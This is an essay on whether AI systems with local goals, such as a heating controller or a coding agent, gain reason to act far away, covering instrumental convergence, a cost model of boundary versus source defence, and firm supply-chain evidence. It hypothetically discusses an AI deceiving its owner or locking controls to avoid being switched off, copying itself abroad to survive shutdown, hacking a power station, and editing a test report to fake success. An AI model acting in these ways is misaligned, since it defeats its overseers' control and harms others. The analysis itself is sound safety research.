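# Whether an AI system with a local goal has reason to influence distant parts of the world

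## What it means for a goal to be local

A local goal concerns only a small part of the world. A heating controller's goal may be to hold one room at 21 °C. The goal of a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs software with little supervision, may be to make one codebase pass its tests. Whether either system meets its goal is judged only by the state of that room or codebase.

It is less obvious how far away such a system has reason to act. Heating the room takes fuel from elsewhere, and a power cut that begins a hundred kilometres away can cool the room just as an open window can. The codebase relies on packages that strangers maintain and on servers that other companies own. A system that steers robustly toward a local goal might therefore have reason to influence distant parts of the world, either to get resources from them or to stop threats that start there.

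AI safety researchers care whether a local goal gives an AI system reason to influence distant parts of the world because a well-known argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous begins with the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and power. If local goals are exceptions, developers can make a system somewhat safer by giving it one. Otherwise, a local goal offers little protection by itself.

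### Systems that steer toward a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines steering without referring to minds or intentions. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to evolve toward a small set of states (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that continues to do so despite disturbances along the way (perturbations). The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on, so in the heating example it comprises the heater, the thermostat, the walls and the air. Whether the goal is met depends only on the air, so the air is the target region.

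The simplest example is a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed sideways or its speed changes. Few other changes leave that outcome intact. If the ball were turned into a cube, for example, it would no longer roll. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target and the basin stay the same, but the system now reaches the target despite many more perturbations. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball moved only by gravity, but a capable robot would lift the ball over it. Optimization in this sense is a matter of degree, ranging from the ball alone to the ball with a very resourceful robot.

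The robot also brings new weaknesses. A cut wire or a flipped bit in its memory can stop it, and a reversed sign in its code can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Before the robot arrived, only events that affected the ball or the slope could spoil the outcome. Now anything that disables or reprograms the robot can spoil it too. A threat, then, is a possible event that would either push the target region out of its target configurations or disable the system that keeps it there. Similarly, thick stone walls steady a room's temperature without a controller. Adding a controller steadies it better, but also makes the temperature depend on the controller's wiring, software and electricity.

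Some software has the same property, though most does not. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1.0 and correcting it in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps pull it back toward the right answer. A web server whose data was overwritten while running would probably crash or send out nonsense. An ordinary codebase is like the web server, since nothing restores a line that someone deletes by mistake. But if a coding agent keeps rerunning the tests and fixing whatever fails, the codebase and the agent together form an optimizing system whose target is passing tests.

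Researchers have not agreed on this or any other formal definition of optimization, according to *Defining optimization* by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents. They disagree partly about how to treat a rolling ball. Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong entry *Optimization*, in its May 2026 version, ranks a chess engine well above a ball as an optimizer. An onlooker can predict that the engine will win more easily than which move it will play next, so reasoning backwards from the outcome is useful. That reasoning fails for a ball on a rugged mountainside, because the ball follows the local slope until it gets stuck in a pit. Dovetail accepts that the ball is an optimizer but considers it a dull one, and is interested in agents instead. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought that paper's definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different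 worlds toward its target without knowing in advance which one it is in.

The ball isn't relevant to the question about distant influence because it has no reasons to do anything. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps a further goal. Only a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them can act on such a reason. A simple thermostat can't do this, so the heating controller in the running example has to be much more capable than most real ones.

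### The instrumental convergence thesis

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those aims.

Even if something would help with many goals, whether many agents will therefore pursue it is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of the thesis. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad adds that neither claim settles how much of the useful thing an agent will pursue, and disempowering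 humanity takes far more than the ordinary pursuit of money.

Both points apply to the room. Fuel helps keep it warm, but whether a controller would go and get fuel depends on what else it values and what it can do. The controller could have reason to order a tank of heating oil without having nearly enough reason to seize a refinery.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent aim but doubts how much anyone can predict from it. Without substantive information about an agent's final goals, we can't always rank its options by how much power they bring. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A local goal supplies some of the missing information. If the goal concerns only the air in one room, we can ask directly which distant actions would help.

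Some versions of the argument for power-seeking were not meant to cover local goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its argument on "broadly scoped" goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. The paper also explains why a system trained on narrow tasks may not end up with a narrow goal. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and training may favour the simpler version. Similarly, some people who grow up seeking their neighbours' approval later seek it from millions of strangers.

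A controller trained for years on single rooms might end up with a goal about rooms in general. In that case, training would have failed to produce a local goal. This is a serious practical worry, but it is separate from the worry that a local goal could itself give a system reasons to act far away.

### Five things that can be local

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mixes size with duration in its list of broad scopes. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, treats limits on space, time and effort separately. It defines a task as a goal that gives an AI nothing to gain by working outside a certain region, beyond a certain time or with more than a certain amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task because it covers every paperclip anywhere and at any future time. An order to fill one cauldron by one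 o'clock is bounded in space and time, but an agent may still put endless effort into it because it can always make slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

Effort concerns how hard a system pushes. Five further things concern where and when, and the word "local" can describe any of them.

| What may be near or far | The room at 21 °C | The codebase that must pass its tests |
|---|---|---|
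| Where the target lies | The air between four walls | The files of one repository |
| How long the target must hold (the horizon) | Tonight, or as long as the building stands | One successful run, or every run after every later change |
| Where threats start | A window in the room, or a power station in the next county | A typing error in the repository, or a package that its maintainer withdraws |
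| Where the system can act | One radiator valve, or a bank account and a telephone line | The repository's own files, or any server its passwords open |
| What the system models | One temperature reading, or the weather and the energy market | The source code, or the people who maintain the packages it uses |

Suppose the target region is the air in one room. If the time horizon grows from one night to fifty years, new threats appear, because boilers wear out, gas networks close and owners knock buildings down. Flint suggests that a definition of optimization could include a time limit, so that a system counts as optimizing if it tends toward its target up to some time T. For the room, the choice of T changes what can go wrong, even though the target stays the same.

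Threats can also start far away when the horizon is short. A room with a wood stove and a stack of dry logs has most of its threats close by. Put an identical room on a district heating network, and tonight's warmth depends on pumps and boilers several kilometres off. The two rooms may have the same controller with the same goal. (The builders in one of Flint's examples work in a closed chamber with their own food and power source, which keeps such dependence out of the picture.)

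The things a controller models can also differ from the things it can affect. A controller with a weather feed may represent a cold front over half a continent but be able to turn only a radiator valve. Another may model only its own thermometer, yet draw so much current that the lights dim all along the street. The dimming is a side effect, since the controller did not aim at it. "Reach" means how far from the target region a system's deliberate influence extends, so it excludes such side effects. To have a long reach, a system needs some model of distant things and some means of acting on them.

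Calling a goal local specifies only where its target lies, not how far the influence of the system pursuing it can extend. For example, a coding agent may work for a single afternoon on a repository of forty files, yet have administrator passwords to a company's whole network and a good understanding of how that network runs.

### Locality as a distance

Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) tries to measure how local a goal is by how far from the system one must look to check whether the goal has been achieved. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Maintain the temperature of the room at 23 °C" is less local but still close to the system, and "No death from cancer in the whole world" is much less local. To define the measure, Shimi takes a model of the world that contains the system and finds the smallest ball, centred on the system, that holds everything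 needed to evaluate the goal. If the ball has radius r, locality is proportional to 1/r. Shimi borrowed the idea from distributed computing, where "locality" measures how far into a network one machine must look to work out its own part of an answer.

If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and future. A robot that wants to maximize its twitching over the next second has a more local goal than one that wants to maximize it over all future time. Shimi distinguishes this from whether a goal ever ends. The goal of having one ice cream ends once it is achieved, but the goal of maintaining world peace never ends. A goal can also be both short-sighted and endless, such as having an ice cream within four hours of every moment. A controller that always attends to a room's temperature over the next ten minutes would have this kind of goal too.

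The examples of the sensor and the room rest on a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which discusses what it takes for a device to have beliefs about something in particular. A plain thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers, even if one grants it a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states mean only that something is too much one way or the other.

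Dennett then enriches the device. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that a place is probably cold if it is Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. The more Dennett adds, the harder it becomes to use the device to control anything except a room's temperature. At some point it makes sense to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

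Shimi reads the contrast as one of locality. The plain thermostat's goal concerns its sensor, while the enriched one's goal concerns the room. The abilities on Dennett's list also differ in reach. Weather stripping is at the edge of the room, but buying oil involves a fuel dealer across town. Some of the abilities that tie the device to one particular room therefore also let it act outside that room to serve its goal. Buying oil is a small act, and Dennett was writing about meaning rather than danger, but the device that tracks the room still has a longer reach than the one that tracks the sensor.

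### The prediction and the doubts about it

A summary of *Locality of goals* for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, uses this measure to predict how a system will behave. If its goal is extremely local, usually a goal about the system's internals or its input, one should expect wireheading or tampering, in which the system produces the right signal without the state of affairs that the signal was meant to show. If its goal is extremely nonlocal, one should expect convergent instrumental subgoals such as resource acquisition. Shimi replied that the summary represented the idea well.

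If a system's only goal is for a sensor to read 23, the easiest plan is to warm the sensor or rewrite the number, and neither requires anything far away. If the goal is to cure every case of cancer on Earth, no plan confined to one building will work, and laboratories, money and influence all help.

A coding agent whose only goal is for the test report to show success can achieve it by editing the report, while one that wants working software on every computer in the world would benefit from access to many computers.

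The two running examples are harder to place. Shimi's opening version divides goals into those that focus on the input and those that lie "firmly in the environment", and it attaches convergent subgoals to the environmental ones. On that reading, the heating controller already belongs with the resource gatherers, because a room is part of the environment. The newsletter's version instead uses a device that regulates the temperature of one room as its example of a system with a very local goal. That would put the controller near the tampering end, even though the summary adds that extremely local goals usually concern a system's internals or its input.

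A long comment under *Locality of goals* raises a harder problem, which is whether the measure can be defined at all. One difficulty is that the distance depends on who is looking. Suppose an observer can confirm a system's success by inspecting a memory chip 30 centimetres from it, but the system itself has to check another memory location 200 miles away. The 30-centimetre figure doesn't help predict the system's behaviour if it ends up exerting influence over 200 miles. The distance also depends on the state of the world. If someone moved the room to the other side of the continent, one would have to look that far to check its temperature. For almost any goal about the environment, the worst-case distance has no limit, so the measure may reduce to two values, one for goals about the environment and one for everything else.

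The commenter also objects to using a single number, because it gives caring about a whole galaxy the same score as caring about one vase on its far side. Similarly, the model behind a coding agent may run in a data centre on one continent while the repository sits on a server on another. By Shimi's radius, the agent's goal is then thousands of kilometres wide, even if it concerns only forty files. The commenter proposes measuring the region's size separately from its distance. Describing a goal by its target region does much the same, because the region can be small wherever it is.

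The most basic objection is that a system can never compare its goal with the room itself, only with its readings, its memories and its record of what it has done. The commenter argues that, strictly speaking, no goal is about the environment, because every goal draws on input, internal state and output together. If that is right, a goal about the sensor's reading and a goal about the room differ less than they seem to.

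The objection is correct about evidence, but two controllers that rely only on their own inputs and memory can still behave differently. Suppose each is offered a warm lamp to hold against the thermometer. One accepts because the lamp raises the reading. The other detects that the people in the room are still shivering, treats the reading as a fault and turns on the heating. The commenter comes close to granting this difference by describing an environmental goal as one that gives the system the fullest set of tools against wireheading. The lamp test identifies a local goal by experiment rather than by distance, and a version could be run on a coding agent by leaving the test report open to editing.

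Even a definition that survived these objections would not establish the prediction. The radius describes where the goal is achieved, but the resources and threats that affect it can be anywhere. An agent that cared only about the picture from one camera would have a very small target, but the camera runs on electricity, and the agent might go to great lengths to guard it. Conversely, the goal that a distant star still be shining tomorrow gives nobody on Earth a reason to acquire anything.

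The prediction could be tested with a system that has a small target but a long time horizon, resources and knowledge of the wider world. One example is a controller that must keep one room at 21 °C for fifty years and has a bank account, a good model of the energy market, and evidence that its power station is unreliable.

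## Where threats to a local target come from and where they can be met

The controller with the fifty-year goal and the unreliable power station can install a battery in the basement, so that the room stays warm when the station fails. Or it can try to make the station fail less often, for example by paying for repairs or taking it over. The battery is a boundary defence, which meets a threat at or inside the target region. Making the station more reliable is a source defence, which meets a threat where it starts. Distant threats give a local system reason to act at their source only if source defence offers something that boundary defence doesn't.

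### What can go wrong, and where it starts

One way to find the threats is to trace causes backwards from the target. The air in the room gets its heat from a radiator, which depends on a pump and a boiler. These need electricity, which comes through a substation from power stations that may burn gas from another country. A fault anywhere in this chain can cool the room. Other threats arise outside this chain. Someone in the room may open a window, a cold front may draw more heat through the walls, or a fire may start in the flat below. A war could stop the gas, bring down the power lines and destroy the building.

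The codebase depends on just as much, including other people's packages and host machines. The agent also needs valid credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and enough money to keep running. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the repository, can rewrite the tests, reject the agent's changes or abandon the project.

| Threat | Where it starts | Boundary defence | Source defence |
|---|---|---|---|
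| Room: power cut | A power station or a fallen line | A battery | Repair or run the station |
| Room: cold spell | The atmosphere over half a continent | Insulation and a larger heater | None at present |
| Room: open window | An occupant | Extra heat | Persuade the occupant or lock the window |
| Room: fire | The flat below | Fire doors and sprinklers | Check the neighbours' wiring |
| Room: war | A government | Stored fuel and thick walls | Influence the government |
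| Codebase: missing package | The package's maintainer | A saved copy | Fund the package or take it over |
| Codebase: failed host machine | A data centre | A second machine | Run the data centre |
| Codebase: revoked credentials | A security office | Tests that run without them | Control the system that issues them |
| Codebase: spent budget | A finance department | Fewer and cheaper test runs | Influence the finance department |
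| Codebase: changed tests | The repository's maintainers | Repair the code after each change | Influence the maintainers |

Some of these defences at the source are ordinary. Companies pay to maintain free software they use, and a tenant may report a neighbour's faulty wiring. Others, such as influencing a government, would alarm most people if a heating controller tried them.

The first thing outside the target is the system's own hardware. The heating controller is a box on the wall, and it can break, like the robot in the valley. *The ground of optimization* calls such systems dualistic because one can distinguish the controller from what it controls. A tree, by contrast, has no separate controller and can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

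A power cut can therefore harm the room in two ways, by stopping the boiler and by stopping the controller that would have switched on a backup. The coding agent's hardware may be thousands of kilometres from the repository. If the agent takes care of that hardware, it is already acting far from the repository, even if it never interferes with anything that belongs to a stranger.

### Sealed systems and robust ones

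Most of the threats in the table do not arise in Flint's analysis, because Flint closes the system off. The tree in *The ground of optimization* grows in a sealed cube of space 100 metres on each side, with soil at the bottom and air at the top. This creates another difficulty, because any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power, its materials decay and it fills with uniform gas, so strictly speaking no system keeps moving toward its target forever.

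Flint offers two repairs, which are to use the time limit described earlier or to judge the system on the assumption that something outside it supplies the power. Both are sensible ways to decide whether something counts as an optimizing system. But assuming a power supply rules out the possibility that it fails, and assuming a sealed wall rules out outside threats such as weather and armies. The definition concerns which changes a system can withstand, wherever they start.

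Robustness can still cover outside threats if we define the system more broadly. When the system includes the power station as well as the room, a failure at the station is a perturbation inside the system. A room with a good battery returns to 21 °C after the failure, so the larger system is robust to it, even though the controller has done nothing to the station.

A comment under *The ground of optimization* used the definition to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous. The commenter measured a system's performance on a task by how quickly it reaches the target and how well it withstands perturbations, and the generality of its intelligence by how many different tasks it can solve and how well. As AI systems become more general, people will give them more valuable tasks, and the systems will withstand more perturbations, possibly including attempts to turn them off. People might then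 end up with systems that push strongly toward a target nobody wanted.

The argument doesn't settle where such a system would act. A system withstands a perturbation if it still reaches its target afterwards, so it doesn't have to prevent the perturbation. A coding agent that saves its work after every step, and restarts when the power returns, withstands power cuts without influencing anyone. If it also keeps a copy of itself on a server in another country, it may withstand a deliberate shutdown too. The copy extends the agent's reach, but the agent still hasn't acted on the people who wanted to shut it down. A system has to stop a threat at its source only when the threat would overwhelm anything the system could build near its target, as a large bomb would.

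### How far away a source can be influenced in time

The horizon sets an outer limit on source defence. Light covers about 1.1 billion kilometres in an hour, and no influence travels faster. To help the target, though, an influence must reach the source and its effect must come back before the horizon ends. This route out and back is the return path. If T is the horizon and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the source must satisfy

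d ≤ cT/2.

For a horizon of one hour, d is at most about 540 million kilometres, which includes the Sun but not Jupiter. No place on Earth is more than about 20,000 kilometres away over the surface, so light could make the round trip in less than a seventh of a second. For almost any task that people would give an AI system, the speed of light therefore doesn't rule out any place on Earth.

Real return paths are much slower. Suppose a power line is down and the room must be warm again within four hours. A repair crew drives at 60 kilometres an hour and needs two hours to mend the line, and power then returns almost at once. The crew can help only if the fault is within 120 kilometres. Better insulation would extend this distance, because the room would cool more slowly and the crew would have longer to drive. For the coding agent, a message to a package's maintainer arrives in a second, but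 the maintainer may take a week to answer.

Even when there is enough time, a long plan can fail at any step. If five people must each agree before anyone repairs the station, and each is as likely to refuse as to agree, the plan works about 3% of the time. Each step also takes money or effort. On Earth, the odds of success and the resources required therefore limit source defence far more tightly than the speed of light does, unless a designer has deliberately removed the return path. A longer horizon leaves time for slower plans. A controller with fifty years could wait for a new power station, which nobody can build by tonight.

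### What a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) explains in general terms how a system keeps something steady. In Ashby's account, disturbances start outside an organism, "often far from it", and threaten to push essential variables, such as its temperature, out of their proper range. A regulator responds to keep the variables within that range. An air conditioner is a good regulator if someone in the room, with the blinds drawn, can't tell from the temperature what the weather is like outside.

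Ashby then asks how well any regulator can do. Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and the outcome is the entry where that row and column meet. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. To keep the outcome the same, the regulator must use a different column for each row. Once it has used every column, the next row forces a new outcome. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes will occur across all the disturbances. For example, nine disturbances and three responses give at least three outcomes.

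This is the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different possibilities, usually on a logarithmic scale, so that sixteen possibilities make four bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it in a form that also allows for passive protection:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses. K is the reduction in variety from passive buffering, such as insulation. Suppose sixteen kinds of weather would each give the room a different temperature, and the heater has four settings. Subtracting 2 bits of response from 4 bits of disturbance leaves 2 bits of outcome, so the room will have at least four different temperatures. If insulation removes the differences within each group of four kinds of weather, K is also 2 bits. The minimum then falls to zero bits and a single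 steady temperature becomes possible, though the heater must still have the right settings.

Defending at the source reduces V(D) in this formula. Removing one bit of variety there helps exactly as much as adding one bit of insulation or one bit of range in the heater, so the law gives a regulator no special reason to act at the source. The law is also commonly misread as requiring a separate response to every disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the counterexample of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment, although it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements.

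Ashby compares a tortoise's shell with a fencer. The shell blocks many different blows without any information about them. The fencer wears no armour, and so must watch the opponent closely and prepare for each attack before it arrives. A water bath with a thermostat can't prepare this way, because it can't detect someone approaching with a cold flask and starts heating only after the water cools. Such a regulator can't be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature, the less information the temperature carries about what is disturbing the bath.

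A heating controller needs information from far away to prepare for a distant disturbance, but it can still act nearby. A weather forecast, for example, lets it warm the room before a cold front arrives. In Ashby's basic diagram, a disturbance acts on both the regulator and the environment, and the regulator acts on the environment. No arrow runs from the regulator back to the disturbance. His theory is thus mostly about countering disturbances where they arrive rather than at their source, though he notes that in a large system one can often draw the line between environment and disturbance in several equally good places.

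*An Introduction to Cybernetics* also considers what to do when the regulator is too weak for the disturbances it faces. One can accept a lower standard, build a stronger regulator, or discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to. The last possibility often favours meeting threats at the boundary. Fallen trees, strikes, broken turbines and cyberattacks are very different problems at their sources, but they all affect the room by cutting its power, so one battery deals with them all.

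A controller that took over the power station would face each of these problems separately. It would also face new ones because, as Ashby points out, every part of a system that isn't fully isolated lets in further disturbances. The station needs fuel, staff and spare parts, and any of these can fail. Some sources, however, cause several threats at once. A war can threaten the room's electricity, gas and walls, and preventing the war would remove all three threats.

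### How influence weakens on the way

A controller that steers a local target by acting on a distant source also has to steer through everything in between. A theorem from information theory, which AI safety researchers have applied to optimization at a distance, limits how much of that steering reaches the target. Steering, or optimization, is measured in bits. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of a box's sixteen slots, and someone tips the box so that the marble must be in one of four, they have applied two bits of optimization.

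More generally, let M₀ be the optimizer's direct outputs, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the layers of causes between those outputs and the distant target. Each layer has one probability distribution when the optimizer is at work and another in a reference case, such as one with random outputs. The number of bits at layer i, written Dᵢ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one departs from the other. If the same rules carry each layer to the next in both cases, then

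Dᵢ₊₁ ≤ Dᵢ.

The proof uses the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers. This equals Dᵢ, because the rules for getting from one layer to the next are the same in both cases and so add no difference. It also equals Dᵢ₊₁ plus a term that can't be negative, so Dᵢ₊₁ can't be larger than Dᵢ.

For example, suppose a controller sends one particular message out of sixteen, which is four bits compared with choosing at random. The message goes through two intermediaries, each of which has a half chance of passing on what it received and otherwise passes on one of the sixteen at random. About 1.2 bits remain after the first intermediary and about 0.4 after the second. A perfectly reliable intermediary would lose nothing, but no intermediary can add to the four bits.

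By this measure, a detour through the power station can't give the controller more control over the room than its outputs contained at the start. But the theorem still allows distant action to be powerful in other senses that matter. One comment on the result gave the example of sending a remote server a few lines of code that start up a superintelligence. The message contains few bits, but it could transform the world. The reply was that the sender still couldn't choose a precise target for the superintelligence without sending more bits. Similarly, a controller might trigger something enormous with a single phone call but have little say over the details.

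The result also depends on the reference case. If the reference is a controller that always stays silent, any message counts as infinitely many bits, and the limit excludes nothing. Keeping a room within a two-degree band, when its temperature could otherwise be anywhere in a 32-degree range, takes only four bits at any moment, which either route could carry. The theorem therefore gives a controller some reason to prefer short routes but doesn't rule out long ones.

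### Comparing the two defences

The choice between boundary defence and source defence depends on what each costs and how much risk it leaves. The simple rule below compares them, using invented numbers for illustration. Let L be the loss if the room goes cold. Boundary defence costs C_b and leaves a probability b that the room still goes cold. Source defence costs C_s and leaves a probability s. Acting at the source may also provoke a new threat. For instance, the station's operators might discover the interference and disconnect the building. Let n be the probability that the room goes cold because of this new threat.

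If the probabilities are small enough to add, the expected total is bL + C_b for boundary defence and (s + n)L + C_s for source defence. Source defence is better only if

(b − s − n)L > C_s − C_b.

Suppose a battery costs 1 and leaves a 0.01 risk of the room going cold, which would be a loss of 100. Interfering with the station costs 50 and leaves a risk of 0.001, but it also creates a new risk of 0.02. The battery's expected total is 0.01 × 100 + 1 = 2, and the interference's is 0.021 × 100 + 50 = 52.1. A larger loss would widen this gap, because interfering makes the room more likely to go cold.

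If the interference provoked nobody, n would be zero, and source defence would be the better choice only if the loss L exceeded 49/0.009, or about 5,444, which is more than fifty times the loss in the example. If n were 0.005, the loss would have to exceed 12,250. If the controller already had the battery, adding source defence would reduce its risk from 0.01 to 0.001 but require spending the full 50, which is worthwhile only for losses above about 5,556.

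A long horizon can change the answer. Suppose the figures above cover one year, the controller must buy a new battery each year, and a single payment of 50 fixes the station for good. Over fifty years, the batteries cost 50 and leave expected losses of another 50, for a total of 100. Fixing the station costs 50 and leaves expected losses of 5 from power cuts. If the interference is risky only in the first year, it adds 2, for a total of 57, well below the batteries' 100. If the same risk recurs every year, it adds 100, for a total of 155.

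A target as small as one room can therefore justify source defence, especially when a lasting repair replaces many years of local precautions. A more capable controller may be able to change the station with fewer resources and less chance of provoking anyone, which lowers both C_s and n. But it may also be able to build a better battery, which lowers b. If both defences took almost no resources, the rule would reduce to whether b is greater than s + n. A system that still cared about very small differences in risk would then act at the source for a very small gain, so whether it acts there depends largely on how much defence it treats as enough.

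### Weather, mistakes and opponents

Natural threats are the easiest to meet at the boundary. The strength and timing of a cold front don't depend on a building's insulation or battery charge, so a builder can estimate b from past weather and expect it to stay much the same. Nobody can stop a cold front at its source anyway. Slow changes, such as a warming climate, alter the estimate but leave time to add protection.

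Accidents are different because the people who cause them usually want them fixed. Suppose a package contains a bug that makes the codebase fail its tests. The agent can work around the bug in its own repository, but it may have to do so again whenever the package changes. Or it can extend its reach by sending a correction to the package's maintainer, who can refuse it. Human programmers send such corrections every day. The rule often favours source defence here, because sending a correction takes a few minutes, n is close to zero and every other user of the package benefits.

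When the threat comes from an opponent, none of the probabilities stays fixed. A lock that stops 99% of casual burglars will stop fewer of those who have studied it, so b rises as opponents learn. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats this case as a game in which attacker and defender each respond to the other's last move. Acting at the source may then look attractive, since a burglar in prison can't learn to pick the lock, but n rises too because an opponent can retaliate. A controller that interferes with other people's affairs may also create new opponents.

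The hardest case is a threat from the system's own owner. Suppose the owner wants to turn off the heating for a month to save money. This threatens the target because it would disable the system that keeps the room warm. A battery won't help for long against someone who is free to remove it, so b is close to 1. If the controller can deceive the owner or lock the control panel, the gap between b and s is large, and source defence can be the better option even when the loss is modest. But the owner may be in the next room, so a goal can be dangerous to people nearby without giving the system any reason to act at a distance.

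Whether the owner's decision is a threat depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep the room at 21 °C until the owner decides otherwise, switching off the heating ends the task without making it fail, so the decision is not a threat. The controller may still have a reason to influence what the owner decides, unless finishing early and carrying on count equally toward the goal.

### Firms that buffer and firms that absorb

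Companies have long faced the same choice. James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967), a classic of organization theory, describes how organizations protect their technical core, the part that does the productive work, such as an assembly line. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the book's main claims. Organizations try to seal the core off from outside influences. They hold stocks of materials and finished goods around it, smooth out deliveries and sales, and forecast the changes they can't smooth out, and they resort to rationing if all this fails.

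Thompson also describes organizations that reach further by keeping alternative suppliers, so that none has much power over them. When they depend on only a few suppliers, they seek power over those suppliers through contracts, co-optation (drawing the other side into their own affairs) or a merger. They also try to take over any activity that would be a crucial uncertainty if left to others. A manufacturer may therefore buy the company that makes its parts, which economists call vertical integration. For the heating controller, a battery corresponds to keeping stocks, a second energy supplier to keeping alternatives, and owning the power station to vertical integration.

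*Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos 1999) translates part of the book into formal logic and checks the proofs by computer. One of its assumptions is that an organization that wants to reduce something, and has control over a cause of it, will try to reduce the cause. This would predict that an AI system with control over many distant causes of a threat to its target will try to reduce them. But the assumption leaves out costs and the risk of provoking anyone, which decided the power station example. Kamps and Pólos also use "control" broadly, for any ability to lessen an outside influence on the core, and they derive stockpiling from the same assumption, so a firm can satisfy it either by keeping a warehouse or by buying its supplier.

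Ersahin, Giannetti and Huang (2022), in *Supply Chain Risk*, studied what firms do when they become more worried about their suppliers. They analysed 194,561 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 5,723 companies listed in the United States between 2002 and 2020. They measured risk by counting phrases about supply chains near words such as "risk" or "uncertainty". Companies that talked more about this risk held larger inventories and had more suppliers, including more on the same continent and more that were industry leaders.

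Firms with higher measured risk also bought other companies more often. When a firm's measured risk rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the probability that it merged with a company in a supplying industry rose by 26.8%, from a baseline of 0.51% to about 0.65%, so such mergers remained very rare. Firms short of funds were less likely to respond this way, as one would expect if a high C_s limits source defence.

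Managers might talk about supply risk to justify mergers they want for other reasons. Ersahin and colleagues therefore looked at the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the floods in Thailand, which no American manager could have caused. Firms with suppliers in those countries became more likely to merge with suppliers or customers afterwards. In a later version of the paper, they report that firms facing more risk added nearby suppliers and sometimes bought one, but also kept working with suppliers on other continents and didn't bring the whole chain under their control.

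Both strategies seem to help when something goes wrong. *The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness* (Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang, 2009) examines how share prices reacted to 307 supply disruptions that companies announced between 1987 and 1998. Prices fell less at firms with more slack (spare stock or capacity) and at firms whose businesses were more vertically related. They fell more at firms spread over more regions. These are correlations, and firms that can afford slack or a supplier may be stronger in other ways. Buffering also has a drawback that share prices during a disruption don't reflect. Lynn notes in a review of research on organizational buffering that organizations are generally more innovative and responsive when exposed to the market.

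The comparison with AI systems is imperfect. A firm that buys a supplier also gets the supplier's profits, so it may want the purchase even if the supplier is perfectly reliable. A controller that cares only about one room gains only a steadier supply of heat from a power station, so it has less reason to take one over. But a firm must find a willing seller, raise the money and satisfy the competition authorities. An AI system that could get control of a power station by breaking into its computers would avoid all three steps, and its C_s could be far lower than any firm's.

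## Taking resources from regions the agent does not care about

A controller that could easily break into a power station might do so for the electricity, even if the station never failed. Its goal gives it no reason to value the station, the staff or the surrounding town except as sources of heat for one room. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) mathematically modelled an agent that cares about some parts of the world and not others. They concluded that a powerful agent will tend to strip resources from the parts it doesn't care about. Earlier writers had argued for this only informally, as when Marvin Minsky imagined a machine consuming the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The conclusion depends on how much the agent can still gain from more resources, and an agent with a local goal may soon have nothing left to gain.

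### The model

The model's universe consists of n separate regions. At each step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action aᵢ there. A transition function Tᵢ determines the region's next state, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ), from only that state and action, so an action in one region never directly changes another.

A shared pool of resources links the regions. At each step the agent divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Some resources then come back, which may be more or fewer than went in. Resources can include fuel, machines, techniques and the means of travelling to a region that was previously out of reach.

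The agent has a utility function for each region, and its total utility is the sum:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

U depends only on the final state. The agent knows exactly how the universe works and picks a strategy with the highest U among those its resources allow.

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. The heating controller values one region, the room, and is indifferent to all the others. It acts in those other regions only for the sake of resources.

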